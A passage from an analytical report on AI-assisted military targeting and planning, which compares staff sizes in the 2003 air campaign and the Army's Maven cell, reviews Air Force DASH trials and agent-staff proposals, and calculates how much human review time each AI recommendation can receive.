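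The cell's record against its most important targets was poor. Human Rights Watch (2006), summarizing its earlier study of the invasion, said that the US military carried out more than 50 strikes on suspected hideouts of top Iraqi leaders and killed none of the intended targets. The strikes killed dozens of civilians, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Notes Toll of Cluster Bombs, Strikes in Iraq*, an article about the same study. The number of strikes is so close to the Air Force's 50 leadership missions that the two counts probably cover mostly the same strikes, though neither publisher says so. If they do, about a third of the official time-sensitive missions failed in their main purpose.

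The largest category, the command's 102 missions against weapons of mass destruction, may have a similar problem. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had no stockpiles of these weapons. Some of the missions may have been against missile launchers, which did exist, whatever their warheads held, but the Air Force's table doesn't list them separately.

Human Rights Watch traced the failed leadership strikes to bad intelligence. The military had relied on intercepted satellite phone calls and inadequate corroborating information. A senior official at US Central Command told the organization that the Air Force reviewed strikes for collateral damage "with excruciating pain". The reviews may well have been that careful, but estimating the harm around a building doesn't establish who is inside.

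The 45-minute strike on 7 April shows how little speed helped with this. In Spedero's account, the strike presumably missed Saddam Hussein by minutes. The 2003 cell was quick for its time but often wrong about where its most valuable targets were, so when the corps matches its performance, we learn very little about whether 20 people can review targets well.

### Counting the corps the same way

If the 2,000 includes everyone who supported the 2003 cell, then the people who supported the corps' 20-person cell should be counted too. Even 1,966 would be too few for 2003. Months before the war, Central Command set up teams of analysts to study particular kinds of target. Some of them worked in the center and others at bases in Germany, Virginia, California and Nevada, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Iraqi File* (2003).

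One team had studied Iraqi airfields since December. Brandy Hudson, an image analyst in Virginia, noticed that a picture of an airfield showed a surface-to-air missile system that was missing from pictures taken five hours earlier. After a call to the targeting cell in Saudi Arabia, a fighter destroyed the system less than an hour after she spotted it. Hudson's observation led to the strike, but she was not counted among the 25 or the 1,966.

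The corps' cell also depends on many people outside it. Companies and government agencies operate the satellites that supply Maven's images. People had to label large numbers of pictures before a model could learn to recognize a launcher. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency ran the Maven program when Probasco wrote about it, and a separate contractor, the MORSE Corporation, continuously tested the system. Palantir engineers worked with the corps not only during exercises but also at its base in North Carolina and on several deployments abroad. The cell also relies on the intelligence staff who maintain target files and no-strike lists, the units that fire, and the higher headquarters that approve sensitive strikes.

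| Who is counted | Air campaign in 2003 | Corps using Maven |
|---|---|---|
| The cell | 25 | About 20 |
| The headquarters around it | 1,966 in the air operations center | Probasco gives no figure |
| Analysts elsewhere | Teams at bases in the United States and Germany | Intelligence staff and agencies outside the corps |
| People behind the software | Developers of the cell's coordination system | Staff at 21 or more companies, plus image labelers |
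| Those who carry out the strike | Aircrews, tanker crews and missile units | Artillery, missile and air units |

Only the first row has a number on both sides, and it shows a reduction from 25 to 20. That difference is smaller than the uncertainty about whether each number counts one shift or the full roster. If the 25 were a single shift and the 20 were the corps' full roster, the fair comparison might be 50 or 75 people with 20. If the 25 were the full roster and the 20 a single shift, the corps' cell would be the larger one. None of these readings gives a hundredfold reduction in staff.

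Some of the work has also moved to people whom nobody counts as part of a cell. In 2003, analysts like Hudson searched pictures during the war. With Maven, labelers and engineers do part of that job in advance by training a model to recognize missile systems. This could save a lot of labor overall, because many headquarters can use the same model and it can search every airfield at once. But a headquarters can also ask an analyst who has spent four months on Iraqi airfields, even at three in the morning, whether a new shape on a runway makes sense. It probably couldn't reach a person who labeled training images a year earlier.

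The two cells also did different jobs. The corps was firing at practice targets, while the 2003 cell was redirecting aircraft that had limited fuel and whose crews could be shot down. It covered an area about 500 miles wide and 700 miles long, in a war where aircrews reported 1,660 launches of surface-to-air missiles or rockets. According to US defense officials, the Iraqi government put missile launchers in residential neighborhoods and tanks beside mosques, so the staff often had to weigh the risk of civilian deaths.

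The corps started with less access to intelligence than the 2003 cell. Before Maven, Probasco writes, the Army staff who coordinate artillery and other fires had no easy access to images and sensor data from satellites. The 2003 cell worked inside a headquarters that had 80 surveillance aircraft and space-based intelligence. An Army corps that can find distant targets and pass them to a firing unit on its own has made a real gain, but mainly in which headquarters can do the job. That gain could be large even if the number of people in the cell had hardly changed.

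## Trials and projections of smaller planning staffs

Most of the staff in the 2003 air operations center planned and supported flights, so if software replaces military staff in large numbers, it will probably do so in planning rather than in targeting cells.

A planning cell drafts and compares candidate plans, called courses of action, for a commander, who usually wants several to choose from. The Air Force has tested software that writes courses of action, but most of what officials and researchers say about smaller planning staffs is still projection.

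### Why a plan is harder to check than a target

A plan has no single right answer, unlike the question of whether an object is a missile launcher, which has one even if it takes a long time to find. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) quotes an example from Col. John Ohlund, who leads the Air Force team behind the trials. A bomber might be able to approach its target from several directions, and each route carries its own risks and needs its own tankers, surveillance and suppression of air defenses. If two routes would both work, the choice depends on how much risk the commander will accept and where else the tankers could be useful.

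Each route also depends on many assumptions, for example that the tanker arrives on time and that the enemy's radar hasn't moved since yesterday. If a plan depends on 20 independent assumptions, each with a 98 percent chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is about 67 percent (0.98^20). Real plans have some slack, so one false assumption needn't ruin them. But a reviewer could find all 20 reasonable and still approve a plan with a roughly one in three chance that at least one is wrong.

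Some of these assumptions don't appear in the plan. CSET describes software planning a strike on a target with four long-range missiles. It finds a squadron with two available pilots and two available F-35s, each able to carry two of the missiles. The plan looks complete, but pilots need a special qualification to use the missile. Unless the database includes each pilot's qualifications, someone has to call the squadron and ask.

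The software may need only seconds to find the aircraft, and the call could easily take longer. Officers who write the plan themselves might make the same call while drafting, so they do some of their checking before the plan is finished. If software drafts the plan, a reviewer has to work out which calls to make and then make them. A plan may therefore take longer to check than to generate, and not all the hours officers used to spend writing can be saved.

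### Two processes that software could take over

In *Beyond Targeting*, published in July 2026, Igor Mikolic-Torreira and Emelia Probasco of CSET look for other military processes that could gain as much from software as the corps' 20-person cell reportedly did. They choose the resupply of ammunition to Army artillery and the cycle for planning air strikes.

CSET's first proposal concerns ammunition resupply, since artillery that finds targets faster with Maven also runs out of shells sooner. Staff now forecast how much ammunition the guns will need, collect reports of what each unit has left, write an order by hand, and plan its delivery. The stock reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. Maven already holds the planned targets, and CSET proposes adding data on ammunition stocks and transport units, along with a live map of usable routes. The system would then keep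 an up-to-date draft order ready for an officer to review and produce delivery plans in minutes.

The air tasking cycle is much larger, routinely handling hundreds of targets at a time, and takes 72 hours from the commander's guidance to the first flight. Staff spend about 24 hours developing and ranking targets, 30 hours choosing weapons and assigning aircraft, and six hours writing the orders, with some overlap between the stages. They do much of the work on the target list in spreadsheets and slides, and different headquarters often hold different versions. CSET points out that this is dangerous as well as slow. If one headquarters moves a building to the no-strike list, another working from an old copy may still attack it. A shared database would improve review, whatever happened to the size of the staff.

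CSET would automate the assignment of aircraft almost completely, using the kind of algorithms that FedEx, UPS and Amazon use to schedule deliveries. It would also make writing the orders nearly automatic. Experienced people would still choose the weapons and plan each mission in detail, because CSET doubts that software can do these tasks reliably. Software could, however, gather the information these planners need.

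Assigning aircraft now takes an estimated 12 to 18 hours. CSET took this figure from a 2005 dissertation by three Air Force officers, then compared the dissertation with the Air Force's 2024 manual and found that the timelines had hardly changed. In CSET's optimistic projection, software would generate an assignment in minutes, but the whole step would still take a few hours, nearly all of it for people to review the result and ask for changes.

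The comparison with parcel companies is mathematically reasonable, but those companies know where their vans are and which drivers are at work. CSET considers the lack of similar data about American forces the main obstacle, ahead of writing the software. Individual units often hold the information about pilots and trucks and are reluctant to share it. Military planners also have to account for enemy attacks, which parcel companies rarely face.

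CSET expects staff reductions at every stage it examines but gives no number for either process. Instead, it repeats the phrase "20 do the work of 2,000" to describe what might be possible. Applying this phrase to the air tasking cycle is a problem because running that cycle was the 2003 center's main job. If Maven had already replaced those 2,000 people, new software would have little left to automate in the cycle.

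CSET says the systems it proposes don't exist, although parts of them may be in development. Some air operations centers already use newer planning software with live data, so the savings there might be smaller than a comparison with spreadsheets implies.

CSET warns that people who rely on software may think less critically, trust its output too readily, or stop cross-checking information because they assume the system has already done so. The software may fail on data unlike its training data, and may report high confidence in a wrong answer. CSET also warns that leaders who see how quickly a system moves information may underestimate how many people and how much time the remaining judgments need.

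CSET's account of ammunition resupply shows that last risk. CSET writes that automation would let staff concentrate on reviewing plans, and then that people no longer needed for "review and coordination" could move to other jobs. It also says commanders could use the time they save either to react faster or to review plans for longer. The same hour can't be used for both, and a commander under attack will probably choose to react faster.

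### The Air Force's trials

The best available measurements come from a series of Air Force experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The first, in April 2025, gave participants two weeks to develop working software, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. The second and third compared people with software.

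In DASH 2, developers first watched battle management crews work without AI, then built tools to help the crews choose the best available weapon for an identified target. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) gives the official results. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team that ran the trials, gave a second set of numbers in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. DASH 3 covered longer plans, such as how to move aircraft between bases or carry out a long-range strike. Henley's article for the Air Force reports the initial results.

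| | DASH 2, July 2025 | DASH 3, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Teams building software | Six from industry, one military | Six from industry, one military |
| Operators | US Air Force crews | US, Canadian and British |
| Task | Match a weapon to a target | Build courses of action with several steps |
| Time taken by people | About 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Time taken by software | About 8 seconds | Under one minute |
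| Number of options | People 3, software 10; officially "30 times more" | No count given |
| Options judged valid, people | No percentage given | 48 percent |
| Options judged valid, software | On par with people; 70 percent in one case | 97 percent for the best system |
| Who judged validity | Not stated | Not stated |
| Whether times include review | Not stated | Not stated |

The speed difference is so large that it is probably real, even if the exact times are rough. But the times almost certainly leave out review. If software produces ten options in eight seconds, a person checking them in the same time would have 0.8 seconds for each. The official account describes the final demonstrations as a contest between crews with software and crews without it. The Air Force hasn't published how long an assisted crew took to settle on an option it was willing to use, which would be the useful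 number for that comparison.

The two counts of options in DASH 2 also don't agree. Ten options are just over three times as many as three, not 30 times as many. The general may have been remembering one problem, while the official number could be an average over many problems or over a fixed period.

At the higher counts, review could quickly become the bottleneck. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A person spending one minute on each solution would need more than 100 hours to check one company's output. In practice, reviewers would instead have the software rank the solutions and look at the first few, so they would depend on the ranking to put good solutions near the top.

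The general told The War Zone that not all of the options were viable. He gave the example of software that matched a weapon with an infrared sensor to a target under cloud, where the sensor might not work. He blamed the two-week schedule, which left too little time to build in checks, and expected later versions to account for such conditions. They may well do so for cloud cover. The Department of War reported that one change to one algorithm would have raised its validity from 70 percent to more than 90.

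But an officer who knows the weapon could spot the cloud problem quickly, and better software should remove such easy errors first. The remaining errors, such as the pilot's missing qualification, will tend to be harder for reviewers to spot.

DASH 2 also gives some reason to doubt CSET's view that software can't choose weapons reliably, since the software it tested was about as accurate as the crews after two weeks of development. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because the task in DASH 2 was to choose the available weapon system that would best destroy a target, whereas CSET meant planning a complete mission, including its loadout and crew.

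In DASH 3, experienced crews produced valid plans less than half the time, while the best software did so almost every time. Part of the gap comes from comparing the best system with typical human performance, which would favor the software even if the average system were no better than the crews. The exercise also left out much of what makes plans fail. The simulation couldn't fully include weather, for example, so people added its effects by hand, announcing that an airfield had closed or a flight was late.

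The strength of this evidence depends on how plans were judged valid. If officers scored each plan without knowing whether people or software wrote it, 97 against 48 percent would be strong evidence that software can plan better than people under time pressure. If a computer checked each plan against rules about fuel, range and timing, the software had a large advantage, because its developers could build it to satisfy the same rules. Such a check would also pass bad plans that met every rule.

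The operators' comments suggest that "valid" was a fairly low standard. First Lt. Ashley Nguyen, who took part, told Henley that some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point, so someone still had to supply the other 20 percent. Ohlund said that his team saw no hallucinations, the false or irrelevant output that language models sometimes produce, and the organizers were watching for them. That is encouraging, but a headquarters at war might not have extra staff to watch the software.

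Crews given about 19 minutes wrote plans that failed more than half the time, so they may also be poor at spotting failing plans from the software. They might do better as reviewers than as authors, because finding a fault is often easier than avoiding one. The Air Force could test this cheaply by slipping faulty plans into the next trial and counting how many the crews catch.

### Ten plans instead of three

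To illustrate the general's comparison of ten options with three, suppose a planning cell of 12 people has six hours to prepare for a decision. They spend four hours writing three plans and two hours checking them. Checking takes 24 person-hours, or eight for each plan.

Now software writes ten plans, and the headquarters cuts the cell from 12 people to six. If they still check for two hours, they have 12 person-hours, or 1.2 per plan, which is 15 percent of what each plan got before. The extra plans account for more of this fall than the staff cut does. With all 12 people still in place, each plan would get 2.4 person-hours, or 30 percent of the earlier amount.

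This is too pessimistic if the staff can use the time they no longer spend writing. Six people who check for the full six hours have 36 person-hours, or 3.6 for each of ten plans, still less than half of the original eight. If they quickly discard seven plans and study the other three, each of those gets 12 person-hours, more than the larger staff would have given it.

A smaller cell could therefore check plans more carefully than a larger one did, but only if someone chooses well which seven plans to discard and the commander keeps the six-hour deadline. If the software chooses which plans to discard, nobody will know whether it discarded the best one. If the commander cuts the deadline to one hour, which may be why the software was bought, six people have only six person-hours in total, or two for each of the three remaining plans.

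The ten plans may also have a lot in common. If they all use the same bridge, the staff need to check it only once, which saves time. But a single mistake about the bridge could then ruin all ten plans, and the commander has fewer than ten real alternatives.

### Language models in planning staffs

Several programs are now putting language models into planning staffs, and their sponsors have mostly announced what they hope to achieve. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, gave Scale AI a prototype contract for a planning system called Thunderforge. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the system would combine Scale AI's software agents with a platform from Anduril and a language model from Microsoft, and that the American commands for the Pacific and Europe would get it first. According to Defense One (2025), it would help develop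 campaigns, allocate resources across a theater and make strategic assessments.

The Pacific command later prepared to use its Thunderforge work in Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which the headquarters faces a simulated enemy. In Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise*, Bob Stephenson, the command's director of requirements, said this was the first time the command was using online AI tools to help. He spoke before the exercise, so his account doesn't show whether the plans improved or the staff shrank.

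The U.S. Army is testing its own tool, COA-GPT, which lets officers draw their intentions on a shared map and then generates courses of action. The tool is meant to cut planning from "days or hours to seconds", according to the Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026). The Army published this account midway through a two-week experiment in California, and it contains no measured results. It leaves for future research the question of how generative AI will change the duties of planning staffs.

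Maven is moving in the same direction. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defense institute RUSI, lists tools in Maven for creating, modelling, testing and prioritizing courses of action. When one system writes, tests and ranks the plans, a mistaken assumption about the enemy could pass through all three steps, whereas a separate staff officer testing the plans might have questioned it.

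The best-known figure for what language models add comes from the anonymous official in Katrina Manson's book, who claimed a fivefold gain in targeting speed on top of the tenfold gain from computer vision. It is unclear what the official measured, if anything. Manson's figures for Maven's daily capacity also rise fivefold, but this may not be independent confirmation, because both could easily come from the same estimate.

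If the claim refers to the time from start to finish, it leaves very little room for review. A target that used to take 100 minutes would take ten after a tenfold gain and two after a further fivefold gain. If people had spent even five minutes weighing the evidence, they could no longer do so. The official may instead have meant that the system handles 50 times as many targets at once. Each target could then still get its five minutes, but the headquarters would need 50 times as many hours from its reviewers.

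### Proposals for staffs of AI agents

Some researchers want to redesign the staff itself. In *Rethink Napoleonic Staff*, a report for CSIS, Jensen and Strohmeyer (2025) argue that the present division into sections for intelligence, operations, logistics and so on is too slow. They propose far fewer people working with AI agents, programs that can carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. In The Conversation's *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025), Jensen calls the habit of adding people to solve harder problems the "Napoleonic staff trap". Another motive for change, besides saving labor, is to spread out command posts so that they survive attack, as Military Strategy Magazine notes.

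Jensen and Strohmeyer compare three staff designs that give people very different things to review. In the "networked" staff, each section keeps a small team to check the output of the section's own agent, so an intelligence officer would still review intelligence. They acknowledge that this check could slow the flow of data.

The "relational" staff has fewer people. Groups of agents compete to write whole plans, each group completing a planning cycle within seconds, and a person called a switcher, probably the commander, chooses among the plans. That person would have to judge logistics, intelligence and firepower together. The paper concedes that this is "a tremendous amount to ask any staff officer" and adds that an enemy would have good reason to attack the few people able to do it.

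In the "adaptive" staff, a small team works with a planning agent while other agents adjust the plan as conditions change. The paper favors this design and reports that it scored highest, and that smaller staffs "consistently generated more viable options faster" than larger traditional ones.

No such staff had to plan anything in this study. The researchers gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude more than 200 texts and asked them to assess how each design would perform against a Chinese blockade, missile campaign or landing. About ten experienced officers then discussed the answers in each of three workshops. Jensen and Strohmeyer call the results "only illustrative" and note that the models' answers often relied on the assumption that the AI would work, for example that it would recognize patterns in Chinese naval movements. This assumption naturally favors a staff built around AI.

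The project had connections to both the buyer and a seller of such systems. According to CSIS's page for Jensen and Strohmeyer's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, the Pentagon's AI office supported the work, and Strohmeyer is a director at Scale AI, the company building Thunderforge. The researchers also used a Scale AI platform for the analysis. These connections don't make the designs bad ideas, and the report's main recommendation, that the Pentagon run competing staff designs through the same scenarios and report the results to Congress each year, is sensible.

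Jensen and Strohmeyer also raise a problem that a faster or more accurate AI planner wouldn't solve. Officers often say that plans are worthless but planning is priceless, because a staff that has argued over a plan understands why it rejected the alternatives. Jensen and Strohmeyer concede that agents put this understanding at risk, yet they expect officers to audit the agents' recommendations and to take over when the network fails. A staff that had shrunk because software wrote the plans would then have to write them by hand, with fewer people and less practice.

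## Calculating the time available for each recommendation

How much time a smaller staff has to review each recommendation depends on four quantities:

t = 3600nu / (Rk)

Here t is the number of seconds one reviewer can spend on one recommendation, n is the number of reviewers on duty, and u is the share of their time they spend reviewing. R is the number of recommendations that arrive each hour, and k is the number of people who must review each one. The numerator is the staff's total reviewing time per hour, with 3,600 converting hours to seconds. The denominator is the number of individual reviews they must complete in that hour.

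### From 72 seconds to 3.6

At the thousand decisions an hour that Army leaders hope for, a cell of 20 people has 72 seconds per target if all 20 do nothing but review and each target needs only one reviewer. If an analyst, a lawyer and a weaponeer must each review every target, each review can last 24 seconds. If the staff also spend half their time on other work, such as briefings and radio calls, each review can last 12 seconds. If one commander must see all thousand targets, the commander has 3.6 seconds for each, however many people prepared them.

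These are illustrations, and no source reports that 20 people have carried this load. Vice Adm. Frank Whitworth, the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, used both numbers in one speech, according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025). But he gave the thousand decisions as something Army leaders were trying to achieve with their units, and the 20 people separately, as the size of the corps' cell. A one-line summary on the Military Times website combines them into a goal of having 20 or fewer people "identify and strike" 1,000 targets an hour, which also changes the decisions into strikes. The Army Times article it summarizes doesn't combine the two numbers.

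Vision of Humanity calculates a pace of one decision every 3.6 seconds. Twenty people working in parallel could maintain that pace with each person spending 72 seconds on a decision.

The corps' targeting officer handled 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it, or one every 45 and 120 seconds. The most generous case for the 20 people, 72 seconds, falls between those two times. The case with three looks per target gives each reviewer about half the time the officer took with Maven. The officer's times assume he did no other work. If he spent a quarter of each hour on the phone, he had 34 seconds per target with Maven.

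A headquarters could also decide how long each review should last and calculate how many reviewers it needs. Five minutes is a short time to decide whether a building is a barracks, but giving each of a thousand targets an hour one five-minute review would require about 83 people working without a break. Three such reviews per target would require 250 people.

So far, the pace of strikes in war has been much slower than a thousand targets an hour. CSIS says American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, or about 42 an hour. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* says they struck more than 13,000 over the first 38 days, or about 14 an hour. Twenty people giving each target three looks would have had nearly 10 minutes per look on the first day and 28 minutes on average over the 38 days.

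The campaign presumably had many more than 20 reviewers, so the actual review times could have been longer. But the published counts cover only targets that forces struck, and reviewers also spend time on candidates they reject. If the staff considered ten candidates for every target struck, the same 20 people would have had about one minute per candidate on the first day and three minutes over the longer period. Without the number of candidates and reviewers, outsiders cannot tell how rushed the review was.

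### Why an average overstates the time

The formula assumes that a reviewer always has something to check and never has two things to check at once. In a real headquarters, recommendations pile up at some times and stop at others, and reviewers cannot use idle time to check recommendations that have not yet arrived.

Suppose that one reviewer's checks average 60 seconds and that recommendations arrive at random moments. If 50 arrive in an average hour, the reviewer is free for ten minutes of it, but the average recommendation still takes 6 minutes from its arrival to the end of its check, because many arrive while the reviewer is busy with others. At 57 an hour the average rises to 20 minutes, and at 60 the queue grows without limit. The reviewer could handle 60 an hour if they came at even intervals, but with random arrivals the reviewer loses time in every lull and has no spare time to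 catch up.

In this simple case, the average time in hours is 1/(60 − R), so it rises steeply as R approaches 60. The calculation also assumes that the lengths of the checks follow an exponential distribution, with many short checks and a few very long ones. If every check took exactly 60 seconds, the averages would be 3.5 and 10.5 minutes instead of 6 and 20. Real checks probably vary a good deal, since a launcher in an open field takes less time to check than one beside a village.

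An item's evidence gets older while the item waits in the queue. After 20 minutes a launcher may have driven away, or people may have gathered around it. The queue doesn't by itself reduce scrutiny, since the reviewer can still spend a minute on each item. But at 57 items an hour, about 18 others are waiting on average, and the obvious way to shorten the queue is to spend less time on each one.

Delays are longer when marks arrive in batches. If a satellite pass produces 30 marks at once and a reviewer needs a minute for each, the last review ends half an hour later, and the average mark is finished 15.5 minutes after it arrives. If no other marks arrive that hour, the reviewer is busy for only half of it.

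These bunches delay small staffs more than large ones, even when each person has the same load. Two reviewers who share a queue of 100 recommendations an hour clear the average one in 3.3 minutes, including waiting time, while one reviewer with 50 an hour takes 6 minutes, because with two people somebody is more likely to be free when several items arrive together. A headquarters that halved both its staff and its number of targets would therefore have longer waits, even though the calculated review time per recommendation would stay the same.

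Preventing long waits takes more reviewers than the average load requires, so some of them will often be idle. Those reviewers will look unnecessary to someone trying to cut staff.

### How many machines one person can supervise

Engineers have studied a similar problem for decades: how many robots or drones one person can look after. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call this number the fan-out. It depends on the neglect time (NT), which is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and on the interaction time (IT), which is how long a person needs to put it right:

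fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT

If a drone can fly for nine minutes alone and then needs one minute of attention, one person can manage ten of them. The review-time formula for one fully occupied reviewer uses the same arithmetic, but gives the number of seconds instead of the number of machines.

Olsen and Goodrich explain why real operators fall short of this ceiling. A person who manages more robots has to remember what each one is doing, so each interaction takes longer. Extra robots may also have nothing useful to do. A designer can also increase the neglect time by making the robot slower, which raises the fan-out but doesn't get more work done.

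The formula also leaves out waiting. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the time (WT) that a drone in trouble spends waiting for a busy or unaware operator:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each drone in the example waits two minutes every time it needs its operator, one person can manage only four drones instead of ten.

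To measure such waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones attacking air defenses. Each person used one of four versions of the software, ranging from a plain table of times to a system that armed and fired by itself unless the operator objected. Adding the waits to the formula cut the predicted capacity by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the version. Queues accounted for less than half of the waiting. Waits in which the operator hadn't noticed that a drone needed help averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for waits in the queue.

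One version of the software predicted when the operator would be overloaded and recommended schedule changes to prevent it. Its users fixated on these predicted problems and lost track of what else was happening, so they took longer to notice drones in trouble. This is worrying for targeting, because Maven also directs people's attention with recommendations.

However, only three people used each version, which Cummings and Mitchell say limits how far the results generalize. None had flown drones operationally. Reviewing targets also differs from flying drones because the software can list each new recommendation so that nobody overlooks it. The closer parallel is a change in the surroundings of a target that staff have already approved. A reviewer working through new recommendations may not notice that a bus has stopped beside a launcher approved ten minutes earlier.

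The same paper cites several earlier studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. At that limit, a reviewer whose checks average a minute would handle 42 recommendations an hour rather than 60. The 20-person cell's 72 seconds per recommendation would fall to about 50, and its 24 seconds to about 17. Reviewing without a break would add time but probably make the reviews less careful.

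Later work suggests that overload can also lower total output. In *Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Wickens, Gosakan and colleagues (2013) searched the literature and built a model in which each extra vehicle adds less than the one before, until productivity falls. If target review works the same way, sending a staff more recommendations would, past some number, reduce how many it handles properly.

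### When a smaller staff has more time

Cutting a staff reduces n, but software that collects the data can increase u. This is the best argument that fewer people could examine each target more closely. Drew Cukor's 97-to-3 split between collecting data and analysing it shows how large the effect could be.

Suppose a headquarters of 100 people spent three person-hours on analysis each hour. Software then takes over the collecting, and the headquarters keeps only ten people, who spend all their time on analysis. They put in ten person-hours of analysis each hour, so if the number of targets hasn't changed, each target gets about 3.3 times as much analysis as before, from one-tenth of the staff.

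If the headquarters keeps only one person, that person can provide one hour of analysis, compared with three from the old staff, so each target gets a third of the old time. The break-even point is three people, or 3 percent of the original staff. By this reckoning, a cut to one-tenth would leave plenty of time for better review, but a cut to one-hundredth would make review worse even if the software did all the collecting perfectly.

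In either case, the analysis time per target falls as the number of targets rises. The table gives this time as a multiple of what it was before the staff cut.

| Staff remaining | Same number of targets | Twice as many | Ten times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 3.3 | 1.7 | 0.33 |
| 3 percent | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| One-hundredth | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.03 |

With a tenth of the staff, the headquarters can handle 3.3 times as many targets before each one gets less analysis than it used to. The tenfold increase that CSIS attributes to Maven would far exceed that. Army leaders have stated their goal in decisions per hour, which suggests that they would use much of the saved time to handle more targets.

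The inputs to this calculation come from different sources and describe different work. Cukor was describing intelligence analysts, Joe O'Callaghan's one-tenth figure is for planning staffs, and Probasco's one-hundredth figure probably compares a cell with an entire headquarters. To tell whether review improved in a real headquarters, we would need to know what share of its work used to be analysis, how much its staff was cut and how much its throughput changed. No source gives all three for the same headquarters.

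The result depends especially on the 3 percent figure. If analysts spent 10 percent of their time on analysis, cutting staff to one-tenth would leave the analysis time per target unchanged. If they spent 30 percent, the same cut would reduce it to a third. Cukor said "like 3 percent" in an interview, so either is possible. The share may have been higher still in the 2003 cell, which already had software to gather much of its data.

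The calculation also treats all the time spent collecting information as lost to review. Some of that time was surely wasted, such as when analysts copied coordinates from one screen to another. But an analyst who rings another office for a report may learn from its writer that the source is shaky. Software that delivers the report instantly saves the call, but the analyst may never hear that the source is in doubt. The remaining staff also need to be able to analyse, and people who moved files can't take over from an image analyst without training.

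Even if Cukor is wrong by a factor of two, a moderate staff cut could leave more time for review, as long as the number of targets stays about the same. This argument is much weaker for the hundredfold cut Maven is famous for.

### Ways round the limit

Headquarters can give some recommendations more time than others, for example through tiered review, in which some people look quickly at everything and pass the doubtful cases to others. Suppose that 15 of the 20 people take the first look at a thousand recommendations an hour and pass 50 of them to the other five. The first look lasts 54 seconds, only 18 seconds less than if all 20 shared the work equally. Each doubtful case then gets another six minutes.

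That trade is worthwhile if the quick look picks out the right cases, but nobody examines the other 950 again. If 20 of the thousand are wrong and the first reviewers refer 15 of those to the second group, five errors remain among the 950, even if the second group never makes a mistake. Hurried reviewers are most likely to miss errors that look ordinary, such as a former barracks that now houses families, because nothing in the image would prompt a closer look.

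Software could do the sorting instead, since Maven's models assign confidence scores to what they detect, according to Vision of Humanity. People would then have more time for the low-scoring cases. However, they would give the least attention to incorrect detections with high scores, where a human check would help most.

Automatic rejection removes weak candidates before anyone sees them. If software discarded 800 of the thousand, the 20 people would have six minutes for each of the remaining 200. This is probably the safest of the shortcuts for civilians near a possible target, because a wrongly discarded candidate doesn't lead to a strike. But the military may leave a real launcher free to fire. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* gives an accuracy of 60 percent for Maven's older tests. A filter with that accuracy could discard many real targets.

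A headquarters can check the discards by sampling, but rare mistakes are hard to find that way. Suppose that the 800 discards include ten real launchers. One reviewer who spent an hour checking 60 randomly chosen discards, at a minute each, would find less than one launcher on average. This would take only a twentieth of the staff's time, and over a few days it would show how often the filter goes wrong, but it would not find most of the launchers the filter missed.

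With batch approval, a reviewer accepts a group of similar recommendations at once. At a thousand recommendations an hour, 20 people could each spend the full hour on one batch of 50. They could check anything the targets have in common once for the whole batch, such as whether the rules of engagement permit attacks on that type of vehicle. They could then study ten of the 50 for about six minutes each.

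Checking a random sample of ten targets from a batch of 50 works quite well against an error that affects many of them. If five of the 50 are wrong, the sample has a 69 percent chance of including at least one, and the reviewer can then stop the whole batch. If only one is wrong, the chance is 20 percent. Nobody looks individually at the other 40 targets before they go forward, so batch approval suits image labels much better than strikes. An officer who accepts one recommendation after another without studying any of them is in effect approving a batch without carefully checking a sample.

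The simulation by Cummings and Mitchell tested another shortcut. In its most automated version, the software announced that it was about to arm or fire, and the operator had 30 seconds to veto the action. Waiting reduced capacity least in this version, but still by 36 percent. At a thousand actions an hour, about eight of these 30-second periods would be open at any moment. Twenty people could in principle watch every one in full, but a single commander would again have 3.6 seconds for each. Because the software proceeds unless someone vetoes the action, anything people don't get to in time goes ahead unchecked.

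Preparing targets in advance is the only one of these methods that can give every target a long review. If 20 people are on duty at all times throughout the 72-hour air tasking cycle, they work 1,440 person-hours, or about 86 minutes for each of a thousand targets. On the day of the strike, they only have to check whether anything has changed.

But this works only once. If commanders want another thousand targets every day, the 20 staff have to prepare several days' lists at the same time, which leaves 480 person-hours for each day's list, or 29 minutes per target. In a long campaign, the formula therefore applies to preparation too, with R as the average rate over the whole period. A military that has spent years of peacetime building up target files can exceed that rate until the files run out. The first day of the war with Iran had more than 1,000 targets, about three times the daily average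 over the next five weeks. That would fit a campaign that began with prepared targets, although forces may also have slowed down for other reasons, such as a shortage of weapons.

CSET suggests that software could shorten the 72-hour cycle. In a long campaign, this wouldn't by itself reduce the time for review, because the same people would still be preparing the same number of targets each day. A shorter cycle would also help with the main weakness of preparation, because approved files would have less time to go out of date. It would do little for a launcher that first appears this morning, because no file exists and whoever is on shift has to divide their attention between it and other work.

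## Experiments on people who check machine recommendations

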